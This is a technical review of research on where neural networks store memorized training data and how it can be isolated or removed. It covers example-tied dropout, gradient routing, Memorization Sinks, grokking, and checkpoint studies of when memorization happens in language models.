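If ordinary training mixes memorized data with general ability, researchers can try to change the training to keep them separate. Maini and colleagues did this for image classifiers with a method called example-tied dropout. It divides the neurons in each layer into two groups. The first group is active for every picture. Each picture also gets a small set of neurons from the second group, which are active only when the network trains on that picture. After training, the researchers switch off the second group.

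They tested this on ResNet-9 with 10% of the training labels wrong. The table gives accuracy before and after switching off the second group.

| Dataset | Wrong labels reproduced | Correct training labels reproduced | New pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

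On CIFAR-10, 3.1% is close to what a network would score if it had never trained on the wrong labels. The final network misclassifies 17.3% of new pictures. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign any particular wrong label about 1.9% of the time. The loss of correct labels is only partly damage, because most of the correctly labeled pictures that the network now gets wrong are ambiguous or unusual, or were mislabeled in the original dataset, so it had probably memorized them too.

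The always-active neurons had enough capacity to learn the wrong labels, even though the network stored them mostly in the reserved neurons. As a control, Maini and colleagues trained a sparse network with only 40% of its weights, to match a version of example-tied dropout in which 40% of the neurons were always active. The sparse network still learned 99.8% of the wrong labels. The number of always-active neurons did have some effect, however. When each picture had 20% of the neurons in reserve, raising the always-active share from 10% to 60% increased the wrong labels left after removal from 2.8% to 6.9%, and the correct labels that survived from 86.9% to 95.0%.

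However, during training the method uses a table outside the network to assign neurons to each picture. An ordinary network has no such table, so its weights must both recognize the picture and store its label.

### Routing a topic into chosen weights

Another approach leaves the neurons active and controls which weights each example can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by altering backpropagation, the step-by-step calculation of gradients from the output back to the input. Let $v$ be a number computed inside the network, and let $u$ range over the numbers that the network computes directly from $v$. The altered gradient is

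$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

If every $\alpha_{vu}$ is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. Setting some to 0 for an example stops that example from changing the weights behind those connections. The network's predictions still use all the weights.

In one experiment, researchers added extra neurons to a 28-million-parameter language model and trained it on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. On selected tokens in the stories that did, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in certain layers, or made it negative, so that most of the learning would happen in the extra neurons. They then deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

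Cloud and colleagues also labeled only some of the forest stories and trained the model on the rest in the ordinary way. Deleting the extra neurons then removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than retraining it without the labeled stories did. Their explanation, which they call absorption, is that the labeled stories create features for forests in the extra neurons. Because these neurons are also active on the unlabeled stories and already reduce the error there, the other neurons have less to learn.

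A comparison with an earlier method, DEMix, supports this explanation. DEMix gives labeled and unlabeled stories separate MLPs, so the one reserved for forests never helps predict an unlabeled forest story. Deleting that MLP worked only when all the forest stories had labels. In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one of the numbers that the network keeps for each position. After training, words such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento" were also strongly associated with that number.

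Absorption depends on features that related texts share, so it is good evidence that training can localize a topic but weaker evidence that it can localize individual passages. A random canary, for example, has no related texts except copies of itself.

Removing the chosen neurons also sometimes damaged other abilities. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, including "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. The researchers then trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary pages and briefly tried to restore its virology knowledge using two texts. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology texts, but only 0.03 higher on ordinary pages. The topic was separable only after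 the rest of the model had adjusted to the neurons' removal.

### When strict routing fails

Ghosal and colleagues tested a stricter form of gradient routing on their repeated stories. They divided each MLP layer into memorization neurons, which only the repeated stories could change, and general neurons, which only the other stories could change. Even with all the neurons switched on, this model predicted new stories much worse than an ordinary model did. Switching off the memorization neurons made its predictions even worse, and the damage grew as training continued.

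The predictions are probably poor in part because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories, which made up 12,800 of the 32,800 story appearances.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the damage from switching neurons off to co-adaptation, in which separately trained neurons come to depend on one another. Suppose a memorization neuron learns to raise a certain word's score by 1 in a repeated story and by 0.3 in similar stories. The general neurons train while this 0.3 is present, so they learn to supply 0.3 less, even though they don't store the repeated story themselves. Switching off the memorization neuron then leaves the word's score 0.3 too low in the similar stories.

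They prove this for a linear network that trains on the memorized example once and then takes $N$ steps on other examples, with learning rate $\gamma$. After the memorization neuron is gone, the output for an input $x$ differs from that of a network that never trained on the example by at least

$$N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N c^2\|x\|,$$

where $c$ is the smallest overlap between any two inputs. Ghosal and colleagues interpret this as predicting that co-adaptation increases with further training. But the formula increases only for about the first $1/\gamma$ steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, it peaks after roughly 100 steps and then falls toward zero. The theorem shows that co-adaptation can happen, but it doesn't explain why the damage in the experiment kept growing.

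This result doesn't rule out gradient routing in general. In the forest experiment, training on ordinary stories could change every weight, and the researchers restricted the updates only from selected tokens in the other stories. The drawbacks were still similar. The model got worse at ordinary stories in proportion to the amount of data the researchers routed, and it needed repair after the deletion.

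*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that reduces these drawbacks. It calculates all the gradients normally, then discards the changes that examples of the target topic would make outside the reserved weights. The original version blocks the gradient partway through the network, which also distorts the gradients for other weights. The new method also switches off the reserved weights for part of the ordinary data. The rest of the network then has to predict those examples without them, which in principle counteracts co-adaptation.

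The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each transformer block for biology. After they removed the reserved weights, the model's loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 1% of the full computation. The equivalent figures were about 62% for related subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, and about 95% for general topics. The original version of gradient routing learned far more slowly. Its final losses were roughly those that a model trained without the biology articles had reached after a fifth of its training.

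Retraining the model on biology showed that the knowledge was not merely hidden. The model took 350 steps to return to the loss of an ordinary model, the same number as a model trained without articles on biology or related subjects. A model that had been put through a standard unlearning method after training took only 50 steps.

However, the model had never learned much biology. Even before the reserved weights were removed, it predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation. When the researchers reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology articles change some of the other weights, this figure rose to 70%. It fell to 12% after removal, so removal was somewhat less thorough than in the first version. Too little room in the reserved weights may have limited learning in the first version, but the researchers changed the number of neurons and the routing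 together, so the effect of each is unknown.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much unlabeled data affects the rest of the network. They trained models on English and Spanish stories and routed text labeled as Spanish to reserved weights, but left some of the Spanish text unlabeled. After they removed the reserved weights, a 64-million-parameter model trained with 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabeled data had leaked. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

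When Shilov and colleagues measured gradients without any routing, Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights, as expected if absorption occurs. But English and Spanish text changed the other weights by similar amounts. The researchers suggest that the direction of those changes may matter more than their size.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the approach to larger models by routing gradients into adapters on frozen networks with up to 32 billion parameters, but it targets behaviors rather than memorized text.

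### Memorization Sinks

*Memorization Sinks* adapts example-tied dropout to language models. In the first experiments, all the stories shared 70% of the neurons in each MLP layer, and the other 30% formed a pool of memorization sinks. Each story's identification number determined which 30% of the pool was active, so the same story always activated the same sinks. Unlike strict routing, this method let every story change the shared neurons. Because any given sink was usually inactive, the shared neurons couldn't learn to depend on it.

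The shared neurons could still have memorized the repeated stories, since they trained on them too. Ghosal and colleagues argue that interference prevents much of this. When different stories require similar changes, as they do for grammar, the changes reinforce one another. Details specific to one story get no such support, and training on other stories gradually erases them. A simplified form of their result for the amount memorized in a group of neurons is

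$$\text{memory} \approx ka - (N-k)\rho b.$$

Here the story appears in $k$ of $N$ training steps, and each appearance adds $a$ to the neurons' memory of it. Each step on another story removes $b$ if the neurons are active, which happens in a fraction $\rho$ of those steps. $\rho$ is 1 for shared neurons and 0.3 for sinks. Suppose a story appears once every 40 steps, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.02$. Between two appearances, the shared neurons lose 0.78 of what they gained and the sinks lose 0.23. In a test that repeated one story every 40 steps, the story's loss did fluctuate less with sinks than in ordinary training.

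After the researchers switched off the whole pool, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to roughly two thirds of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them, so the shared neurons still held some information about those stories.

They then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens, mostly web text plus a small set of repeated children's stories. After ordinary training, loss was about 200 times lower on the repeated stories than on new ones. Switching off the sinks closed more than half of this gap, and the models still did about as well on new stories as ordinary models trained with the repetitions. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can learn from repeated text while keeping much of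 the memorized detail in assigned neurons. But the researchers didn't test whether someone determined to extract the passages could recover them from what remained.

The experiments also separate memorization as a whole from general ability, which is easier than separating one passage from another. The first model had 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer, so its pool contained about 1,230 neurons per layer, and each story used about 370 of those. Switching off one story's sinks would also switch off an average of about 30% of every other story's sinks.

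Shilov and colleagues tested a variant of their own method that resembles Memorization Sinks, and it removed biology knowledge less efficiently than leaving the biology articles out of training. Their variant reserved one fixed set of neurons for a whole topic, so the result is little evidence about giving each passage its own set. Both lines of work suggest that some weights should learn from all the training data. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) likewise reports that separate modules nearly match data filtering when they share a common core, but that without one, each module has to relearn basic language from limited data.

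### Capacity and the choice of place

A network trained with Memorization Sinks can have the same number of weights as an ordinarily trained network and see the same repeated stories, yet store what it memorizes differently. A network of that size therefore has enough capacity to keep much of its memorized data separate from its general ability. If ordinary training at the same size doesn't produce this separation, lack of capacity alone can't be the reason.

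This comparison isn't quite fair to the ordinary network, because the sinks depend on an identification number that the ordinary network doesn't receive. It would have to identify each story from its opening words. That seems feasible, since telling 100 stories apart takes only about 7 bits, and Nguyen and colleagues found that attention could distinguish 1,000 random sequences it had never trained on. But nobody has shown that the ordinary network could do this and keep the stories separate without making its other predictions worse.

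Capacity may still affect how much separation harms performance, because a network with little spare room is hurt more when some of its neurons are set aside. In the tests of Memorization Sinks, smaller models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size at predicting new stories.

These methods also depend on information that ordinary training doesn't use, such as topic labels or a consistent identification number. When Ghosal and colleagues gave repeated stories the wrong number 10% of the time, the sinks still isolated the memorized text, but at 50% they did so much less well. The success of these methods is therefore not evidence that ordinary training would localize a passage. The closest result in these experiments came from the ordinary network that memorized canaries, where researchers could use integrated gradients to erase random text with little damage to the rest.

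## What training checkpoints show about timing

The comparison of canaries with stories used networks that had finished training, so it can't show whether the canaries were separate when they first appeared in training or became separate later. A study of checkpoints saved during training could show which happened.

Capacity experiments can't show when during training a network memorizes its data, because the plateau in memorization comes from comparing separate networks trained on datasets of different sizes. When Morris and colleagues write that models memorize until their capacity fills and then begin to generalize, they are describing what happens as the dataset grows, not as training proceeds.

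Morris and colleagues also plot the bits that one model stores at each step of training. For most dataset sizes, the curve rises and then levels off at nearly the same height. The curve shows when the total stops growing, but each point is a total for the whole network, so it would look the same whether the bits stayed in the weights that first held them or moved to others.

### Storage that moves behind a level total

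The network of two matrices, with output $(A+B)x$, shows how such a move could happen. (The following example is an illustration and doesn't come from any of these studies.) Suppose that training has reached $A = M$ and $B = 0$, so that $A$ holds everything, and that it then continues with a small weight decay $d$ on $A$ alone. With squared error, equal learning rates and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and with suitable units of time, the matrices change at the rates

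$$\dot A = (M - A - B) - dA, \qquad \dot B = M - A - B.$$

Weight decay shrinks $A$ a little, which leaves the output slightly short of $M$. The error gradient repairs the shortfall, but it is the same for both matrices, so half of the repair goes to $A$ and half to $B$. $A$ therefore loses ground at a rate of about $d/2$, and $B$ gains what $A$ loses:

$$A \approx e^{-dt/2}M, \qquad B \approx \left(1 - e^{-dt/2}\right)M.$$

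With $d = 0.01$, the output never falls more than about 0.5% short of $M$. Yet $A$ holds only half of the memory after about 139 units of time, and less than 1% after 1,000. The memory leaves $A$ much more slowly than training would correct an ordinary error in the output, which would take about two units. A plot of stored bits would stay almost flat. Ablating $A$ would destroy the whole memory at the start but change the output by less than 1% at the end.

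Storage also moves if the decay acts equally on both matrices. The difference between them shrinks at rate $d$, and each ends up with half of the memory. Without decay nothing moves, because the gradient is zero once the output is right. Real layers are less interchangeable than these matrices, so the example shows only that storage can move while the total stays level.

### Grokking and two timescales

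During grokking, a real network's internal computation changes while its answers to the training questions stay the same, so training accuracy doesn't reveal the change. Song and Ye cite two 2023 studies of grokking. Vikrant Varma and colleagues describe a competition between a memorizing circuit, which the network learns quickly, and a generalizing circuit, which it learns slowly but which weight decay favors. Neel Nanda and colleagues identified the generalizing circuit in networks that learned modular addition, and traced its formation before accuracy on new examples improved. The network comes to produce the memorized answers with a general rule rather than moving them to a new place.

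Song and Ye's own comparison of the time to learn division with the time to memorize random labels doesn't date storage in any particular component, but it does show how the order of the two depends on size and task. They fitted these formulas for the number of epochs to 99% accuracy:

$$T_{\text{gen}} \approx 8.02\times10^{8}\; p^{-0.452}\, P^{-1.11}, \qquad T_{\text{mem}} \approx 2.94\, e^{15.5 f}.$$

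Here $p$ is the prime number at which the arithmetic wraps around, $P$ is the number of weights, and $f$ is the fraction of the network's estimated capacity that the labels would fill. (The constants come from ten primes and differ from those of the broader curve for random labels.)

For $p = 113$ and a network with 200,000 weights, the formulas give about 120 epochs to learn division and 210 to memorize the labels, so the network should learn the rule first. With 400,000 weights, they give about 57 and 25 epochs, so the network should memorize the labels first and grok later. Adding weights shortens both times, but in this range it shortens the memorization time much more.

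The formulas also predict that for primes above about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), no network of any size would consistently show grokking. In tests on larger primes, Song and Ye found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. The range of network sizes that showed grokking narrowed as predicted, though the limit was inexact.

However, the two times come from separate networks. Song and Ye also acknowledge that a network learning division probably memorizes some answers along the way, and their generalization time doesn't separate out that memorization.

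### When a passage becomes recitable

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) wanted engineers to be able to stop a training run early if the model was going to memorize private text. They used Pythia models, whose checkpoints and training data order are public, and followed passages from the first 23 million training sequences, about a sixth of the total. They counted a passage as memorized if the model recited 32 tokens of it exactly.

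Their first checkpoint came when the model had just trained on all these sequences. In the model with 12 billion parameters, 92% of the passages recited at that point were still recitable at the end of training. But they made up only half of the passages that the finished model could recite. If the finished model recited 1,000 passages, the checkpoint would have recited 500 of them, plus about 45 that the model later lost. The share rose to 64% by the third of seven checkpoints and to 92% by the sixth. (An earlier draft reported much higher shares because of an error in the analysis code.)

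So half of the recitations appeared after the model had finished with that part of the data. Further copies in later data may explain some of them. Recitation can also improve because the model gets better at language in general and needs less stored information to complete a passage. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), Huang and colleagues continued training Pythia models from different checkpoints and mixed in chosen passages at a fixed rate of one in every 10,000 examples. Models that started from later checkpoints memorized longer stretches. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, shuffled passages were harder to memorize than the originals at every starting checkpoint except the one at 10,000 steps, so natural wording seems to have helped only once the model had learned enough about language.

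Requiring an exact match further delays the date at which the test detects memorization. If a model predicts each token in a 32-token passage correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will recite fewer than one passage in 1,000. At 98% per token, it will recite about half. Most of the information about a passage can therefore be in the weights long before the test detects any of it.

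### Tracing the loss through examples and layers

Eichin and colleagues avoided this problem by following the loss itself. Their method takes one training step and one passage $x$, and divides the change in the loss on $x$ among the examples in the batch. Let $u^z$ be the amount that example $z$ subtracts from each weight. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. Example $z$ then changes the loss on $x$ by

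$$I^z(x) = -\Phi(x)\cdot u^z = -\|\Phi(x)\|\,\|u^z\|\cos\left(\Phi(x), u^z\right).$$

Averaging the gradient along the line makes the contributions add up exactly to the change in loss, whereas the gradient at the starting weights alone would only approximate it. The remaining contributions come from weight decay and from momentum, the optimizer's running average of earlier gradients.

The size of a contribution depends on how sensitive the loss on the passage is to changes in the weights, how large the update is, and how closely the update aligns with the direction that most reduces that loss. Because the dot product is a sum over weights, the researchers could also compute it separately for each layer. A training example might lower the loss on a passage by 0.2 through its changes to one layer and raise it by 0.1 through its changes to another, for a net drop of 0.1.

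They applied this to Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from random initialization to step 130,000. They chose 32 memorized passages with more than five copies in the training data and 32 with five or fewer. Two control groups of the same size contained passages that had similar numbers of copies but that the finished model couldn't recite.

In the model with 1 billion parameters, memorized passages aligned better with their own updates than the controls did. The average cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent passages, about 0.25 for rare ones and about 0.18 for controls. A passage's alignment with its own update is below 1 because the optimizer rescales the gradient for each weight. The alignment was strongest in the lower layers, where the passages were also most sensitive to changes in the weights.

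From step 256 onward, updates from the rest of the training data increasingly counteracted memorization of the frequent passages, mainly in the lowest four layers. Weight decay also counteracted it in those layers. The effect of other data on the rare memorized passages stayed near zero on average. Eichin and colleagues conclude that frequent passages need their many copies because training keeps erasing them, while rare ones remain stored in directions that other updates hardly affect.

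If frequent passages are repeatedly erased and repaired, their storage has many chances to move. In the two-matrix example, steady erosion and repair move the memory from one matrix to the other. The lower layers remained the most sensitive throughout training, which suggests that storage did not shift entirely to the upper layers. It could still have moved between weights within the lower layers.

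For these results, the researchers inserted their passages into a batch at each checkpoint and simulated one training step, rather than tracing the passages' real appearances. The influence scores therefore measure the effect an appearance would have at that checkpoint, which may differ from the effect of earlier appearances.

The public checkpoints also lack the optimizer's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues left out momentum and estimated the recent size of each weight's gradients from 256 other sequences. With the momentum setting they give for Pythia, a real update combines the current batch's gradient, multiplied by 0.1, with the average of earlier gradients, multiplied by 0.9. A sequence seen in real training therefore has most of its effect over the following steps, which a single simulated step can't reproduce.

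### How early is the early separation?

The model's loss on frequent memorized passages separated from its loss on the controls at around step 256. Its loss on rare memorized passages did so at around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model ranked the correct next token first more than 80% of the time in memorized passages, almost double the rate for the controls. Its grammar score, measured on pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, first leveled off at about the same time. Eichin and colleagues infer that much memorization happens very early and alongside basic generalization.

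Step 1,000 is too early for the model to have memorized the rare passages. The deduplicated training set contains 207 billion tokens, according to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), and each step uses about 2 million, so the first 1,000 steps cover about 1% of the data. If the copies are randomly placed, a passage with five copies has about a 5% chance of having appeared by then. The model would have seen one or two of the 32 rare passages, so something other than memorization must cause most of the gap in their average loss.

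The most likely cause is that these passages were easier to predict to begin with, perhaps because they resemble other text. The controls had similar numbers of copies, but the researchers didn't match them for predictability. The timing for the frequent passages is uncertain for the same reason. By step 256, the model has seen about 0.26% of the data, and a passage needs roughly 270 copies for an even chance of appearing by then. Some widely copied texts have that many, but the frequent group includes any memorized passage with at least six copies.

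Eichin and colleagues' prediction test supports the same conclusion. They trained simple classifiers to tell the 64 memorized passages from the 64 controls, using measurements from one checkpoint at a time. At checkpoints up to step 256, accuracy was already 67 to 69%, where guessing would give 50%. At step 10,000, a classifier that used only the loss reached 84.4%, and one that also used the alignment and sensitivity measures reached 90.6%, a difference of eight passages. In the largest model, the corresponding accuracies were 77.3% and 88.3%.

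The extra measurements clearly help, but using equal numbers of memorized and unmemorized passages makes prediction look easier than it would be in practice. If only one passage in 100 were memorized, a classifier that misclassified 10% of each kind would wrongly flag about eleven passages for every memorized one it found. These accuracies therefore can't be compared directly with the results of Biderman and colleagues, who tested exact recitation across millions of training sequences.

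### Weights identified early in training

To link these influence scores to locations in the network, Eichin and colleagues added up each weight's scores for the 64 memorized passages, from the start of training to a chosen checkpoint. They then set the highest-scoring weights in the finished model to zero, excluding the embeddings. With scores up to step 2,000, removing one weight in 5,000 stopped almost all recitation in the 1-billion-parameter model. With scores from later in training, removing one in 50,000 was enough. The smaller removals raised the loss on control passages by less than 0.1.

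Weights that stood out at step 2,000 still mattered for recitation more than 100,000 steps later. This is the study's best evidence that something about memorization settles early. But most rare passages can't have been stored by step 2,000, because a passage with five copies would have had only about a 10% chance of appearing by then. The scores seem to mark weights that a passage would change when it appeared, or that the model would later use to recite it.

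The model probably uses some of these weights to retrieve many different passages. When the researchers set a single attention head in the first layer to zero, the model could recite only 6 of the 64 passages, and its loss on control passages rose by about 0.25. One head seems unlikely to store nearly every passage in the sample separately, but many passages could need it for retrieval. The researchers found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

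The tenfold drop in the number of weights may also have occurred either because storage became more concentrated as training went on, or because the later scores are more accurate, since they add up measurements from more checkpoints. Ablating the model at each checkpoint could distinguish these explanations, but Eichin and colleagues ablated only the finished model. They also pooled the scores of all 64 passages, so the test can't show where any one passage is stored.

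The results also show why how much a component changes is a poor guide to storage. The simulated updates were largest in the input embeddings, but setting high-scoring embedding weights to zero damaged the model's performance on control text as well as its recitation. Although memorized passages aligned with their own updates most strongly in the MLP layers, most of the weights removed in the successful ablations were in attention layers.

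### Components that change roles

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) looked for changes inside a larger model, OLMo-7B, as it learned facts. They tested 160 facts, such as capital cities and film directors, at 40 checkpoints up to step 200,000 and in the finished model at step 651,581. Accuracy first reached 80% at about step 25,000 for facts mostly about places, and at about step 70,000 for people's names.

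At each checkpoint, researchers worked backward from a predicted token and kept only the components whose contributions exceeded a threshold. They then classified attention heads by how widely the heads contributed: to text in general, to the names of subjects and answers, to answers for one type of fact, or to individual answers. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads kept changing roles after the model had become reliable. Of the heads specific to individual answers at step 200,000 or at the end of training, only a fifth were in that category both times.

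One would expect this if the network reorganized its recall while accuracy stayed high. However, more than two thirds of training lies between those two checkpoints, so the low overlap doesn't imply rapid change. The categories are also sensitive to small differences. In a type with 17 facts, a head that contributes to one answer counts as specific to that answer, but a head that contributes to two counts as specific to the type, because two out of 17 exceeds the 10% threshold.

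MLP layers looked more stable, but Hakimi and colleagues treated each layer as a single component and applied a much higher threshold to it. They warn that thousands of neurons could exchange roles without changing the layer's category. Their method also traces contributions to an answer without removing any components, so a head with a new role may be reading stored information by a different route while the information stays in the same place.

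### What rewinding can date

Stephenson, Maini and their colleagues studied image classifiers using layer rewinding, which returns one layer of a trained network to its weights from an earlier checkpoint. If the network still gives its memorized labels after a layer returns to its weights from epoch 20, the layer's changes after that epoch weren't necessary for those answers. By trying earlier and earlier checkpoints, a researcher can find when the layer's last necessary change took place.

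That date can be far from when most of the information arrived. In the two-matrix example, $B$ holds almost the whole memory at time 1,000. Rewinding $B$ to its state at time 10 leaves only about 5% of the memory there, but the correct answer still gets the highest score. A researcher who counted correct answers would conclude that $B$ stored the memory before time 10, although half of it arrived after time 139. Measuring the answer's probability would reveal the drop.

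If rewinding a layer to an earlier checkpoint destroys the answers, it is still uncertain when the layer stored them, because the old layer may not work with the newer ones around it. Rewinding also starts from the finished network, so it can't detect a place that held the information for a while and then lost it.

### A test that could date localization

A better test would follow the same items through one run and intervene at many checkpoints. Researchers could insert random and natural passages into the training data at known steps. For each passage, they would train a second network from the checkpoint just before the insertion, using the same data without that passage. At every later checkpoint, the difference between the two networks' code lengths for the passage would measure how many bits of it the first network had retained.

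They would then replace one component at a time with its counterpart from the twin, and measure how many of those bits disappear and how much memorization of the other planted passages declines. They would also retest the components found at one checkpoint at all the others to see whether they remain important. If the total stayed level while a small set of components came to account for more of it, the information would have become localized after it was stored. If one set lost its effect as another gained it, the storage would have moved.

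The reverse transplant would help separate storage from retrieval. If a component from the main network makes the twin better at predicting the passage, the component must carry information about the passage, because the twin was not trained on it. A failure would be less informative, since the component may need other components to work.

Twin models can also diverge for reasons unrelated to the planted passage, which would make their components incompatible. A second twin, trained with a different passage in the same place, would show how much damage comes from incompatibility alone.

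Hakimi and colleagues judged that causal tracing would take too much computation for 40 checkpoints of a model with 7 billion parameters. A smaller model would be more practical. With 64 passages, 33 checkpoints and 16 layers, replacing each layer once per passage at each checkpoint takes 33,792 short tests, not counting training the twins and checking for damage to other text. Searching for neurons or directions within each layer would take many more tests.
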